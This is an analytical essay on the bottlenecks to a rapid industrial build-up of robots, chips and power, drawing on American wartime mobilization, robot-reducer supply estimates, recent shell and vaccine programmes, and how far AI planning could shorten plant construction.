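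### Serial and parallel expansion

Suppose a robot maker buys joints from one firm, which buys gears from a second, which buys grinding machines from a third, which buys castings from a fourth. The four firms need 6, 12, 18 and 24 months respectively to expand. If each waits until its customer has finished expanding, the whole chain takes 60 months. If all four start on the same day, it takes 24 months, because that is how long the slowest firm needs.

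Firms usually have a reason to wait for confirmed orders before expanding, since a foundry that doubles its capacity for a robot boom that never comes may go bankrupt. Even short waits add up along a supply chain. If each firm starts expanding three months after its customer does, the foundry finishes after 33 months.

A project's *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that sets its total length. When all four firms start together, the foundry alone is the critical path, so halving the gear maker's time would save nothing. When each firm must wait for the previous one to finish, saving a month at any firm shortens the total by a month.

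Starting together works only if the firms can expand without each other's extra output. If the gear maker cannot open its new plant until it has additional grinding machines, the gears take at least 18 + 12 = 30 months, no matter how early anyone places an order. If the grinding-machine maker also needs the extra castings, and the joint maker needs the extra gears to run its new lines, the total is back to 60 months.

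A deep supply chain does little harm to a small expansion but a great deal to a very large one. A gear maker that needs ten more grinding machines can outbid another buyer for machines the toolmaker would have sold anyway, but it cannot get ten times the toolmaker's yearly output that way.

The hardest case is an industry that needs its own product. Suppose toolmakers own 100 machine tools and can make 100 new ones a year with them. If they sell everything, customers receive 100 a year and output never grows. If they keep half for their own workshops, output grows by half each year, but customers receive only 50 tools in the first year and 75 in the second. Customers will have received fewer tools in total until the fourth year, and they pull well ahead only after that. This is probably one reason the first doubling is so slow in Binder's model.

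### Machine tools in the war

In 1940, machine tools were a bottleneck for American industry. These are the lathes, grinders and milling machines that cut metal parts. According to Time's *Bottlenecks*, $100 million to $150 million worth of them made most of the country's industrial production possible in a normal year, including $2 billion to $3 billion worth of cars. About 800 small family firms built them, with little or no mass production, and Time reported that a specialised tool could take up to two years to produce.

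William Knudsen, head of the federal Office of Production Management, told a House committee in April 1941 that machine tools were the first thing the arms programme had needed. He put their output at about $200 million in 1939 and $400 million in 1940, and said $750 million was likely in 1941 (Office for Emergency Management, *Defense*, 1941). Output in 1941 reached $840 million, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, and the industry's workforce had grown from 43,000 to 110,000 in two years. Floor space grew only 30% in 1940, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*, so the doubling of output that year must have come largely from hiring and from working the existing shops harder.

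Orders grew even faster. At the end of 1940 the backlog equalled about a year of output at full capacity. By Pearl Harbor the industry was delivering $100 million worth of tools a month, and the War Production Board then asked for $166 million.

According to American Machinist, a trade magazine, its former publisher Mason Britton, who set priorities for machine tools, found the government convinced that it needed new plants but largely unaware that they would be useless without tools. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, describes delays caused by the shortage of machine tools. In the spring of 1941 four engine makers, including Ford, were behind on deliveries for lack of them. The Martin bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its equipment by 1 January 1942 but had only half its machine tools. The shortage reached the lowest tier of subcontractors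 and then held up engines and airframes that were waiting for their parts. Nobody can measure the lost output, and aircraft makers had an interest in blaming their suppliers. But almost every large one named machine tools as its main problem at some point between 1940 and 1943.

A new aircraft assembly plant took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to reach full operation, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. It produced its first acceptable aircraft after 18 months. An engine plant took 23 months. Converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new plant took to build. Conversion saved time in most other cases. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940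 had produced an aircraft.

The government shortened the wait by ordering early. In the summer of 1940, aircraft makers were refusing contracts while Congress argued over profit limits and taxes. On 15 August the War Department let them buy tools, jigs and materials, which cost more than the buildings, before contracts were signed. British and French orders had come even earlier. They paid for much of the early growth in engine plants and, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year.

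By the end of 1942, about two and a half years after the rush began, the aircraft industry had most of its tools. Aluminium then became the main shortage, especially the forgings and extruded shapes that aircraft needed. That shortage eased after the summer of 1943. By then the country had a substantial surplus of machine tools, and officials later cancelled three new aluminium plants. Surpluses are normal when everything is ordered at once, because some of the orders turn out to be mistakes. A government at war could accept the cost of those mistakes more easily than a private toolmaker could.

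### How short the wartime chain was

Hot Air's *The Two-Front Illusion*, a sceptical essay on whether the United States could again mobilise for two wars at once, argues that supply chains are more spread out than they were in the 1940s. Foundries, grinding shops and toolmakers then stood near the final assembly plants, it says, and a tank's engine block could go from casting to assembly within one region. A modern anti-ship missile may use wafers from Japan, infrared detectors from France and software compiled in Taiwan.

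Wartime aircraft production was spread across many companies. Ford's Willow Run plant made kits of B-24 parts that other companies assembled in Texas and Oklahoma. Subcontractors made about 30% of all airframes by weight, and they passed work on to their own subcontractors, through several tiers. *The Production Record* cites one estimate of more than 162,000 subcontractors in the industry, and the B-29 alone had thousands.

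The wartime supply chain also relied on only one or two companies for some products. The Aluminum Company of America made all the country's aluminium in 1940. Two firms made practically all the shock-absorbing struts for landing gear and held all the patents. Officials had to press reluctant suppliers to let newcomers in, and a division of General Motors, Ford and several other companies eventually made the struts too. This worked because a competent metalworking firm could learn to make a strut within a year or two.

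The wartime supply chain was long, but almost all of it lay within the United States and Canada. The main exception was natural rubber, and once Japan held the plantations, ordering early could not have increased the supply from them. This supports the essay's better point that a government cannot direct suppliers it does not know about or has no authority over.

China now fits the description of a regional industry better than America does. Denain and Rivière note that makers of robot parts, robot assemblers and their customers are in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters, which lets them change designs faster than the Japanese firms that used to dominate the industry.

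### Robots and their reducers

To find which component would run out first, Denain and Rivière divided world output of each part by the number in a typical robot, which gave the most robots that current supply could support. The limits are lowest for *reducers*, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thigh. At six per humanoid, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and at four per humanoid these are also enough for 500,000. Production of strain wave gears, which fit into wrists and fingers, is enough for a million. Current reducer production therefore limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number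 made in 2025.

The real ceiling is lower, because Denain and Rivière assume that the whole supply goes to one kind of robot. Their figures imply that each four-legged robot uses four planetary reducers. They project that by the end of 2027 the world will be making about 500,000 four-legged robots and 200,000 humanoids a year. Together these would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the industry makes today, so the industry has to grow even without a surge in demand.

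Most other parts are plentiful because much larger industries already buy them. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion motion sensors of the kind found in phones, and tens of billions of bearings. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. Some parts are scarcer than these but less scarce than reducers, and their supply would matter at millions of robots a year. The table shows the multiple of present output needed for 10 million humanoids, even if nobody else bought the parts.

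| Component | Humanoids a year that present supply allows | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10x |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8x |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7x |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2,500,000 | 4x |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3x |
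| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2x |

Denain and Rivière think their figures for the lower rows are probably too low, since few makers publish their output. Still, a tenfold rise in the output of reducers alone would only move the shortage to sensors and screws, much as the wartime shortage moved from machine tools to aluminium. All of these suppliers would have to expand at the same time.

They expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Their reasons are that reducer makers need no clean rooms and work to tolerances of micrometres, while chipmakers work to nanometres, and that Chinese firms accept low margins and invest heavily. They compare this with solar panels and batteries but do not show how they reached the 10 to 30 times figure.

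The wartime toolmakers offer a rough check, since they too were mostly small precision-metal firms facing a sudden rush of orders. According to Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, their output grew about 7.5-fold in three years, from $200 million in 1939 to an expected $1.5 billion in 1942. If reducer output doubles by the time demand surges at the end of 2027, and then grows at the toolmakers' rate, it would reach 15 times today's level by the end of 2030, enough for 7.5 million humanoids a year. This is within Denain and Rivière's range, though reaching the top of it would take twice the toolmakers' growth. The toolmakers' figures are in dollars, so rising prices may account for some of the increase.

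New reducer plants need gear-cutting and grinding machines from suppliers, and the component ceilings do not count those machines. If reducer makers order them before robot demand is certain, the machines could be made while the plants are being built, without adding delay. If reducer makers wait for that certainty, the time needed to get the machines adds to the construction time.

Complex hands could make the shortage much worse. If the industry adopts hands as complex as those on Tesla's current Optimus, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. If the number tripled from 22 to 66, and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's supply of those gears would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Warehouses and light manufacturing can probably use robots with simpler hands, which is a good reason to start a rapid expansion there.

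### Chip plants

A robot maker can add a supplier of gears far more easily than a chip designer can add a chip plant. Hundreds of processing steps must work together in the plant. After the machines arrive, engineers spend months on *qualification*, the testing that shows a new plant, process or part works reliably enough to use.

Chip plants take much longer to build in some places than in others. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, broke ground on its main plant for 5-nanometre chips in Tainan in January 2018 and reached volume production in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Its plant in Nanjing, China, which used an older process, took just under two years. Its first Arizona plant, announced in May 2020, took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production at the end of 2024, although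 TSMC was already running the same process in Taiwan. TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. Its second Arizona plant, announced in December 2022, is due to start production in 2027.

Advanced chip plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sold between 40 and 55 a year from 2021 to 2025. Each contains more than 100,000 parts, and one German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors, which take many months to polish and test. In late 2022 ASML planned to have the capacity to make 90 machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It was planning for ordinary commercial growth and might have aimed higher with unlimited money. But the plan would have less than doubled capacity in three to four years, while the reducer forecast requires output to grow at least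 1.7-fold every year.

In wartime, when a product had only one supplier, other firms were licensed to make it. A company given ASML's drawings would still lack the mirrors and the people who know how to align them, so licensing would probably not help within three years. Building plants quickly also helps little without the machines. China can build a chip plant as quickly as anyone, but the Dutch government has not let ASML sell it extreme ultraviolet machines, so its chipmakers have had to make fine patterns by repeating steps on older equipment.

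Memory chips are scarce for partly different reasons. The chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, said in August 2026 that the shortage would last through 2030. He may be right, though a company negotiating long contracts gains when its customers expect scarcity. Memory makers lost heavily when prices collapsed in 2023, so they have reason to add plants slowly. Some of the shortage therefore comes from the serial waiting in the four-firm example, and customers could shorten that wait by guaranteeing purchases years ahead.

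SK Hynix announced a new site at Yongin in South Korea in 2019 but began building the first plant there only in February 2025, with completion planned for 2027. Permits and disputes over water and electricity took up much of the six years before construction. A determined government or a better plan might have shortened that wait, but not the construction itself, which is planned to take a little over two years.

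### Turbines, transformers and reactors

Buyers of power equipment face long waits. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to reach an output of about 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. At that rate a new customer would wait about four years, though a turbine takes much less time to make.

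Turbine makers have been reluctant to build more factories. They expanded for an American boom around 2000, and customers then cancelled many of their orders. They also depend on a few specialised foundries for turbine blades, and those foundries supply jet-engine makers as well. A buyer in a hurry would have to pay the foundries to expand at the same time as the turbine makers.

In the United States, the wait between ordering and receiving a large transformer, which raises or lowers voltage on the grid, rose from about a year in 2021 to about two and a half years in 2025. Workers wind the coils largely by hand, and only one American company makes the special steel for the core. Training winders takes time, but it can overlap with building the factory.

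Money does less to speed up grid connections. American power projects that opened in 2023 typically took about five years to go from connection request to operation, compared with less than two for those that opened in 2008. Grid operators have to study each request, and new lines need permits across many properties. Many requests are speculative, and removing them would help without any new construction. Factories and data centres can also avoid the wait by generating power on site, but they would then have to wait for turbines unless they used solar panels and batteries.

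Reactors take years to build even after they have all their approvals. The two newest American ones, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation, and Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years to reach the grid. Chinese builders finish a familiar design in five to six years. China's government approved ten or more reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, so the country should be opening about ten a year by the end of the decade. Building more reactors at once increases the number finished each year but does not shorten the time each one takes, so it would not help an expansion that needs the power within three years.

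Solar panels are the fastest large source of electricity to build. China added roughly 280 gigawatts in 2024. Panels there average about an eighth of their rated power, so this was equivalent to about 35 gigawatts running all the time, well above the yearly output GE Vernova was planning. An expansion in China could therefore add electricity quickly, though its factories would have to store power or stop at night.

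The robots would use little of the electricity. Todd estimates that each would use 3 cents' worth an hour, or about 300 watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten million robots working around the clock would need about 3 gigawatts, the output of three large reactors. Most of the new demand would come from the factories, the smelters and the data centres that run the AI.

### Which waits money and early orders could shorten

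Chips look hardest to expand quickly, followed by power plants and then robots. The order depends on how much of each delay comes from queues or reluctance to invest, which buyers can change, and how much comes from work that nobody yet knows how to do faster.

| Limit | Main cause of the wait | What money and early orders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reducers | Makers have never had to produce so many | A great deal, if makers of grinding machines expand too |
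| Large gas turbines | Backlog, and fear of another bust | A great deal after the first two or three years |
| Large transformers | Backlog, skilled winding, special steel | Similar, with training alongside construction |
| Grid connections | Studies, permits and new lines | Little, though on-site power avoids the wait |
| Reactors | Construction and approvals | Little for the first ones, more for the number built |
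| Memory plants | Fear of a glut, permits, two or more years of building | Guaranteed purchases would bring forward the start |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | One maker and one supplier of mirrors | Some, over several years |

The "two or three years" for turbines is a guess based on how long heavy-industry plants usually take, and a government that waived permits might be faster. The ranking also depends on the country. In the United States, grid connections and transformers could delay a new chip plant, so power might be the first limit. In China, which builds power stations quickly but cannot buy the best lithography machines, chips are clearly the tighter limit.

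Robots also need chips, which the reducer ceilings don't account for. At Todd's initial $10 an hour for running a robot's AI, 10 million robots working around the clock would need nearly $880 billion worth of computing a year. If the cost fell threefold a year, as he expected, the bill would still be almost $100 billion two years later. Even a country with enough gears could therefore build more robots than its chips could run.

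## State power over materials and plants, then and now

When chips, gears or turbines are scarce, there has to be some way to decide which buyers get them first. During the war the US government decided this by order, and sceptics list that power among the conditions an AI-directed expansion might lack. Officials could stop an industry in weeks, but they took much longer to work out how to share steel among the remaining factories.

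### How priority ratings lost their meaning

The government began by controlling which orders firms filled first. In 1940 Congress let the president require firms to fill army and navy orders before private ones. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the Budget Bureau's official history of the war administration, records that Congress widened the power on 31 May 1941. Officials could then also give priority to orders from friendly governments and to contractors' orders to their suppliers, and could divide scarce materials among civilian uses.

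*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes a rating system in which each order carried a letter, A, B or C, and a number from 1 to 10. A factory had to finish A-1 orders before A-2 orders. Officials gave out A-1 ratings freely because an official who had rated a contract A-1 avoided blame if it came in late. Contractors, who could rate their own orders to suppliers, did so too.

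Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate a month and has orders for 150 tons, of which 50 are urgent and rated A-1. The mill rolls those 50 tons first. If officials then rate all 150 tons A-1, the mill goes back to filling orders as they arrive, and less urgent orders delay some of the urgent ones. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and they later added higher ratings above it. The system stabilized only when raw materials were plentiful.

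Priority ratings also did not limit the total amount ordered. By 1942, officials had given top priority to orders for more steel than the mills could make.

### The War Production Board and the end of car production

Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942 and made Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, its chairman. According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the Board could compel any producer to accept war orders and could requisition any property the war effort needed. Nelson disliked using these powers. He used them most often to order firms to stop making less important goods.

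The car industry was the largest case. Officials froze car sales on 1 January 1942, and the last car left the production line on 10 February. American factories made no more until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a page from a history-teaching website. *Conversion*, a booklet from the government's Office for Emergency Management, said that thousands of soldiers would die if the country waited for purpose-built plants. Car companies went on to make more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80% of its tanks and tank parts. Smaller firms also switched. International Silver, which had made tableware, eventually produced three million gasoline bombs a month.

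Officials could stop an industry without knowing what it should make next. A month after Pearl Harbor, Knudsen was still asking car makers whether they could produce machine guns and, if not, who could. The story comes from Bruce Catton, a critic of the early agencies. Gropman considers Catton biased but adds that all sources agree Knudsen's office failed.

The Board also gave up much of its authority. In March and April 1942 Nelson left purchasing to the army and navy, which could place orders without the Board's approval. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later blamed this for many of the Board's difficulties. Gropman doubts that Nelson had a realistic alternative, since the services had bought their own weapons for well over a century and would have fought him. After this change, no one was keeping the total of war orders within what industry could produce.

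### The 1942 dispute over feasible targets

In January 1942 the Board added up the services' programmes for the year. The incomplete total was about $60 billion, while the Board estimated that industry could produce about $40 billion. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Budget Bureau history, reports that industry beat the estimate by 10% but still fell far short of the programmes. The army's programme for 1942 was $62 billion in February. By November the army had reduced it to $31 billion, roughly what it received.

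Roosevelt's aircraft targets were also too high. In January 1942 he asked for 60,000 planes that year and 125,000 in 1943. Factories fell about a fifth short of the first target and nearly a third short of the second.

Targets that were too high could reduce output. Each procurement officer placed contracts wherever he found a producer, and each producer ordered steel, bearings and machines. The suppliers could not fill all the orders, so they started expanding, which took still more steel and machines. Eventually every factory was missing something. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

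In Field's account, these interruptions and hoarding lowered productivity. A manager who did not know when the firm's next steel would arrive had good reason to hoard by ordering early and ordering too much. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months, while builders of escort ships, which the navy urgently needed against submarines, went short.

On 6 October 1942 Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's planning committee, reported that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion and were impossible. Factories were running ahead of schedule on the easy items and behind on the hard ones, so the army was getting only some of the parts of a usable force. Military officers defended their own programmes and asked the Board to cut civilian goods instead. High targets were also defensible because they encouraged everyone to try harder. With Roosevelt's support, Nelson asked the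 Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole programme, and they cut it.

The economists were closer to the truth than the officers, but too cautious. Industry produced 10% more than they had thought possible in 1942. Nelson also doubted that the country could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, but it eventually supplied over a million more.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board first tried to replace ratings with a plan that allotted materials to each factory, based on the contracts, stocks and needs that every large war contractor had to report. Time reported that its own red tape made the plan unworkable. The plan did reveal how much material firms were hoarding.

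Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, announced a simpler system on 2 November. It rationed steel, copper and aluminium, three metals that went into almost every weapon, in five steps:

1. Each agency with a claim on the metals, such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much its programmes would need.
2. The Board estimated the supply, and a committee divided it among the agencies.
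3. Each agency cut its programmes to fit its share and divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its share to subcontractors, along with a number that worked like a ration ticket.
5. The mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the Board.

Under this plan a contractor could not get more steel by calling its work urgent. In the last quarter of 1943, for example, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board gave them 16.9 million, still about 10% more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep up the pressure on the mills. Anyone who cheated faced a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

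Eberstadt expected that limiting three metals would also limit the demand for everything else, since an agency with steel for 100 tanks had no use for 200 engines. The Board therefore mostly did not have to plan individual factories. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the plan a retreat from central planning, although historians usually describe it as the high point. The Board's experience is a caution for anyone who expects an AI to plan an economy in detail, but part of its trouble was that it could not process the reports quickly enough, and a computer could.

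Manufacturers still filled orders for valves, motors and bearings by rating and date, so the navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launching while the army waited for an urgent order. From February 1943 the Board scheduled the scarcest components itself and could move orders from overloaded plants to idle ones. In June it began asking contractors to pass delivery dates and contract numbers down through every tier of suppliers. By February 1944 it had simplified that system because the paperwork was unworkable.

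The metals plan began operating partially in April 1943 and fully in July. By then, 14 agencies were drawing on it, twice the original number (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943).

### Whether the plan came too late to matter

Many historians credit the plan with the rise in arms production of more than three-quarters between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Their statistical tests showed that growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no change in growth when the plan began. Growth in ammunition output did speed up in February 1943, but that was two months before the plan began.

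The metals were also no longer very scarce. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93% of their carbon steel to contractors. If steel had been desperately short, they would probably have passed on all of it.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest two other explanations. Arms production may have been slow at first because plants take time to build, and much of the coordination may have happened through markets. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849, when the prospect of profit drew people and supplies without anyone directing them.

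Their evidence counts strongly against the ration tickets but less strongly against the programme cuts. Agencies knew from November 1942 that rationing was coming, and several of the largest cuts came that autumn, so factories could have benefited from more realistic orders months before the first ticket reached a mill.

Officials took two and a half years to find a system that worked, from January 1941, when the Office of Production Management took over priorities, to July 1943. American forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. During those years the government also made expensive mistakes. It converted locomotive plants to tank production when it needed locomotives more, and it built some factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials.

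The halt to car production is the best evidence that the state's power to command industry mattered. Demand for cars was strong in 1941, and car makers would probably not have given up the whole market voluntarily, however many aircraft the army wanted. An AI-directed expansion with the same power could have factories available for conversion within weeks, but without that power it would have to persuade their owners.

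### Shells after 2022

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly arms production can grow when governments pay for more weapons but leave the rest of the economy alone. The United States was making about 14,000 155-millimetre artillery shells a month when Russia invaded in February 2022. Output reached about 28,000 a month in autumn 2023 and 40,000 in late 2024, a growth factor of about 1.5 a year. The army had aimed for 100,000 a month by the end of 2025, but in mid-2025 output was still around 40,000 and the army had moved the date to 2026. If it meets the new date, the sevenfold increase will have taken about four years.

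Europe had similar trouble. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months, and delivered about half by the deadline. New plants have taken less time to build than to bring to full production. The German company Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later. The company planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027.

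Much of the delay arose because armies had bought few shells for decades and suppliers had shrunk to match. The United States, for example, stopped making the explosive TNT in the 1980s and ordered a new plant only in November 2024. Manufacturers also wanted long contracts before they would expand, because they expected orders to fall once the fighting stopped. Difficult design cannot explain the delays, because a shell is a simple, proven product.

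Plants that make other weapons also have little room to speed up. *Industrial Mobilization* estimated in 2020 that replacing the American stock of major weapons would take 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 years with existing lines running at surge rates, only 1.6 times as fast. In the 1940s the government went much further, converting plants that had never made weapons and building hundreds more. It has not tried this for shells, so the slow growth in shell output since 2022 is a better guide to what a moderately urgent programme can achieve than to what government command could achieve today.

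### Operation Warp Speed

The American vaccine programme of 2020 had far more money than a programme of its size needed, and the government used only a little compulsion. The government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and had committed up to about $18 billion by the end of the year. That summer it agreed to buy 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna before either company knew whether its vaccine worked. With most of the commercial risk gone, companies could make doses while the trials were still running. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December, seven months after the launch.

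Officials also gave vaccine makers priority ratings for supplies such as filters and bags. These ratings worked better than those of 1941, probably because the government rated only a few products from a small industry. But they still hurt other patients. Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease, ran out in December 2020 because the contractor that filled its vials had to do rated vaccine work first.

Manufacturing was slower than planned. The programme originally aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but the companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month. In early 2021 Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor in Baltimore, contaminated up to 15 million doses of another vaccine. The government had paid to reserve the plant well in advance, but that did not make its production reliable.

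Advance purchase would suit robot parts better than it suited vaccines in one respect, because a maker of gear reducers doesn't have to wait for a clinical trial. But an expansion of robots, chip plants and power stations would need the same steel, electricians and machine tools that much of the economy uses. If officials gave the whole expansion top priority, the priority ratings could fail as they did in 1941.

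### What governments can order now

The main American law granting such powers is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews for a few years at a time. It lets officials put government orders ahead of others, allocate materials, and pay firms to add capacity. Its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all with the lower of two ratings. Reserving the higher rating for a few programmes is one way to avoid the inflation of ratings that occurred in 1941.

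Governments have used the act only lightly for power and chips. In June 2022 President Biden declared transformers and other grid equipment essential under it, but Congress provided no money for transformers. In 2023 he used it to put $50 million towards circuit boards and chip packaging, compared with $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies in the CHIPS Act. In August 2025 the Energy Department used the act to set up a group of companies that could plan nuclear fuel supplies together without breaking competition law. None of this resembles the order that stopped car production. The closest recent parallel may be the department's use of the Federal Power Act since May 2025 to keep old coal plants running past their closing dates.

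Governments also use their powers to slow construction. In August 2026 Texas paused grid connections for data centres. Texas runs its own grid, largely outside federal regulation, and had a reputation as one of the quicker places in the country to connect a large new user. Federal officials also halted Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm about 80% complete, in August 2025, and a court let work resume a month later.

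Foreign governments control some of the materials that such an expansion would need. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Elon Musk said the rule had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, whose motors need such magnets. That autumn the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and some car makers had to cut production. In 1942 Washington could give orders to most of the suppliers it depended on, but a government that gives an order to a company today can lose supplies from another country.

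### Waived rules and high bids

Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe governments helping the expansion by waiving regulations in special zones. This would shorten waits for permits, which can be long, but it would not give a factory in the zone first claim on steel or transformers made outside it. The wartime record is mostly evidence about the power to command materials rather than the power to waive rules.

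A July 2025 executive order on data centres is a modest example of federal power over construction. It speeds up federal permits for large projects and opens some federal land to them. States and local authorities still decide most land-use questions, and a federal official cannot waive a state's grid rules by signing an order.

Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on investors' money for the rest, and in principle a high enough bid can replace a priority rating. Suppose a toolmaker can produce 100 grinding machines a year and usually charges $1 million each. Car-parts firms would pay up to $1.5 million. Reducer makers expect to earn $3 million from each machine, so they can offer slightly more than $1.5 million and buy as many as they want.

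An A-1 rating would have given the reducer makers the same machines, but at the higher price the toolmaker collects an extra $50 million, which it can spend on a new workshop. If the government ranks the orders and holds the price at $1 million, it may have to pay for the workshop itself. Jaworski and Fishback describe how officials froze most prices in May 1942 at their highest level of that March. Once prices could not rise, officials needed another way to decide who got the steel. An AI-directed expansion with free prices might never need anything like the Controlled Materials Plan.

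However high the bids, the toolmaker still makes only 100 machines this year. Customers who already have contracts can keep their places in line, whereas a rated order would move ahead of them. If chip plants and power stations bid for the same machines, the price rises without giving the robot industry any more of them. A car company can also decline an offer for its plant, although few boards would refuse a price far above what the plant earns from cars.

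Denain and Rivière do not settle whether the profits from robots would drive industry harder than wartime governments did. Market incentives look strong enough to secure a few components, since a company expecting very high margins can outbid almost anyone for gears. Closing a whole industry is harder, and government orders have a better record of doing that than markets do.

A government could use compulsion as well as high bids, but it would need political support. In August 1941, with Germany in control of most of Europe, the House of Representatives voted to keep drafted soldiers in service by only 203 votes to 202. Car production continued for another six months, until after Pearl Harbor. Voters might accept similar sacrifices for a robot build-up if they believed a rival country was about to overtake them militarily, as they do in *AI 2027*. They would have less reason to give up new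 cars so that companies could build machines that would take their jobs.

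## Which delays AI coordination and design work could remove

A government order or a high bid can put a project first in the queue for steel or machines, but it doesn't shorten the months spent on design, approval and construction. AI planning could greatly shorten some of these steps and barely affect others, so its effect on build time depends on how long each step takes and which steps can run at the same time.

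### Where the time goes when a company builds a plant

The table divides a build into seven parts and gives the main ways to shorten each. The last column lists work that can only be finished by waiting.

| Part of the build | More thinking | More money | More authority | Only time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Most of it | Buying an existing design | Refusing late changes | Tests of new parts |
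| Approvals | Complete applications, faster studies | Little | Most of it | Legal notice periods |
| Contracting | Comparing bids | Paying in advance | Skipping competitive bids | Little |
| Waiting between trades | Most of it | Spare crews and stocks | Moving crews from other sites | Little |
| Equipment lead times | Earlier orders, substitutes | Outbidding others, new capacity | Jumping the queue | Making the machine |
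| Construction | Less rework | Night shifts, prefabrication | Waiving limits on working hours | Hardening concrete |
| Qualification | Finding faults sooner | More test equipment | Accepting a lower standard | Endurance runs |

AI could save the most time in design and in the waits between trades, the electricians, pipefitters and other specialists who work on a site in turn. Suppose a crew needs five things to start a job, such as drawings, pipes and a crane, and each is ready on time four days out of five. If the delays are unrelated, all five are ready on only about one day in three (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Glenn Ballard and Gregory Howell, who studied building sites in the 1990s, found that crews completed only a little over half of the tasks planned for each week. A planner who knew early that the pipes would be late could send the crew to other work.

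Better planning can save a lot of time, but companies have been improving it for decades. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont helped invent the critical path method in the late 1950s. In 1959 they used it to plan a maintenance shutdown at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and planning alone cut the shutdown from 125 hours to 93. Large builders now have the method in their scheduling software, so an AI would start from schedules that already include much of that gain.

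Approvals require both calculations and permission. The Memphis utility, MLGW, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies it, require an engineering study before they connect a customer that wants 5 megawatts or more. An AI could probably do most of the calculations in days. But according to MLGW (2025), the study for a second 150-megawatt connection to a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI was complete by May 2025, and the TVA board had still not voted on the connection.

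### A 24-month critical path

Suppose a plant takes 24 months to build: 10 for design, approvals and coordination, 8 for equipment to arrive, and 6 for construction and testing. Each part starts when the previous one ends. If AI makes the planning ten times faster, the 10 months shrink to one and the build takes 1 + 8 + 6 = 15 months, a speed-up of 1.6. In general, if planning becomes s times faster, the build takes

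10/s + 14 months

Even instant planning therefore leaves 14 months, a speed-up of 1.7.

The tenfold cut is generous because it requires officials to speed up as much as designers. If four of the 10 months are approvals that don't get faster, the total is 0.6 + 4 + 14 = 18.6 months, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

The company can shorten the build further by also ordering its equipment earlier, so that the wait for it overlaps with other steps. The last six months might consist of three months to put up the building and three to install and test the machines.

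| Plan | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in turn | 24 | 1.0 |
| Planning ten times faster | 15 | 1.6 |
| Planning at the usual speed, machines ordered after two months | 16 | 1.5 |
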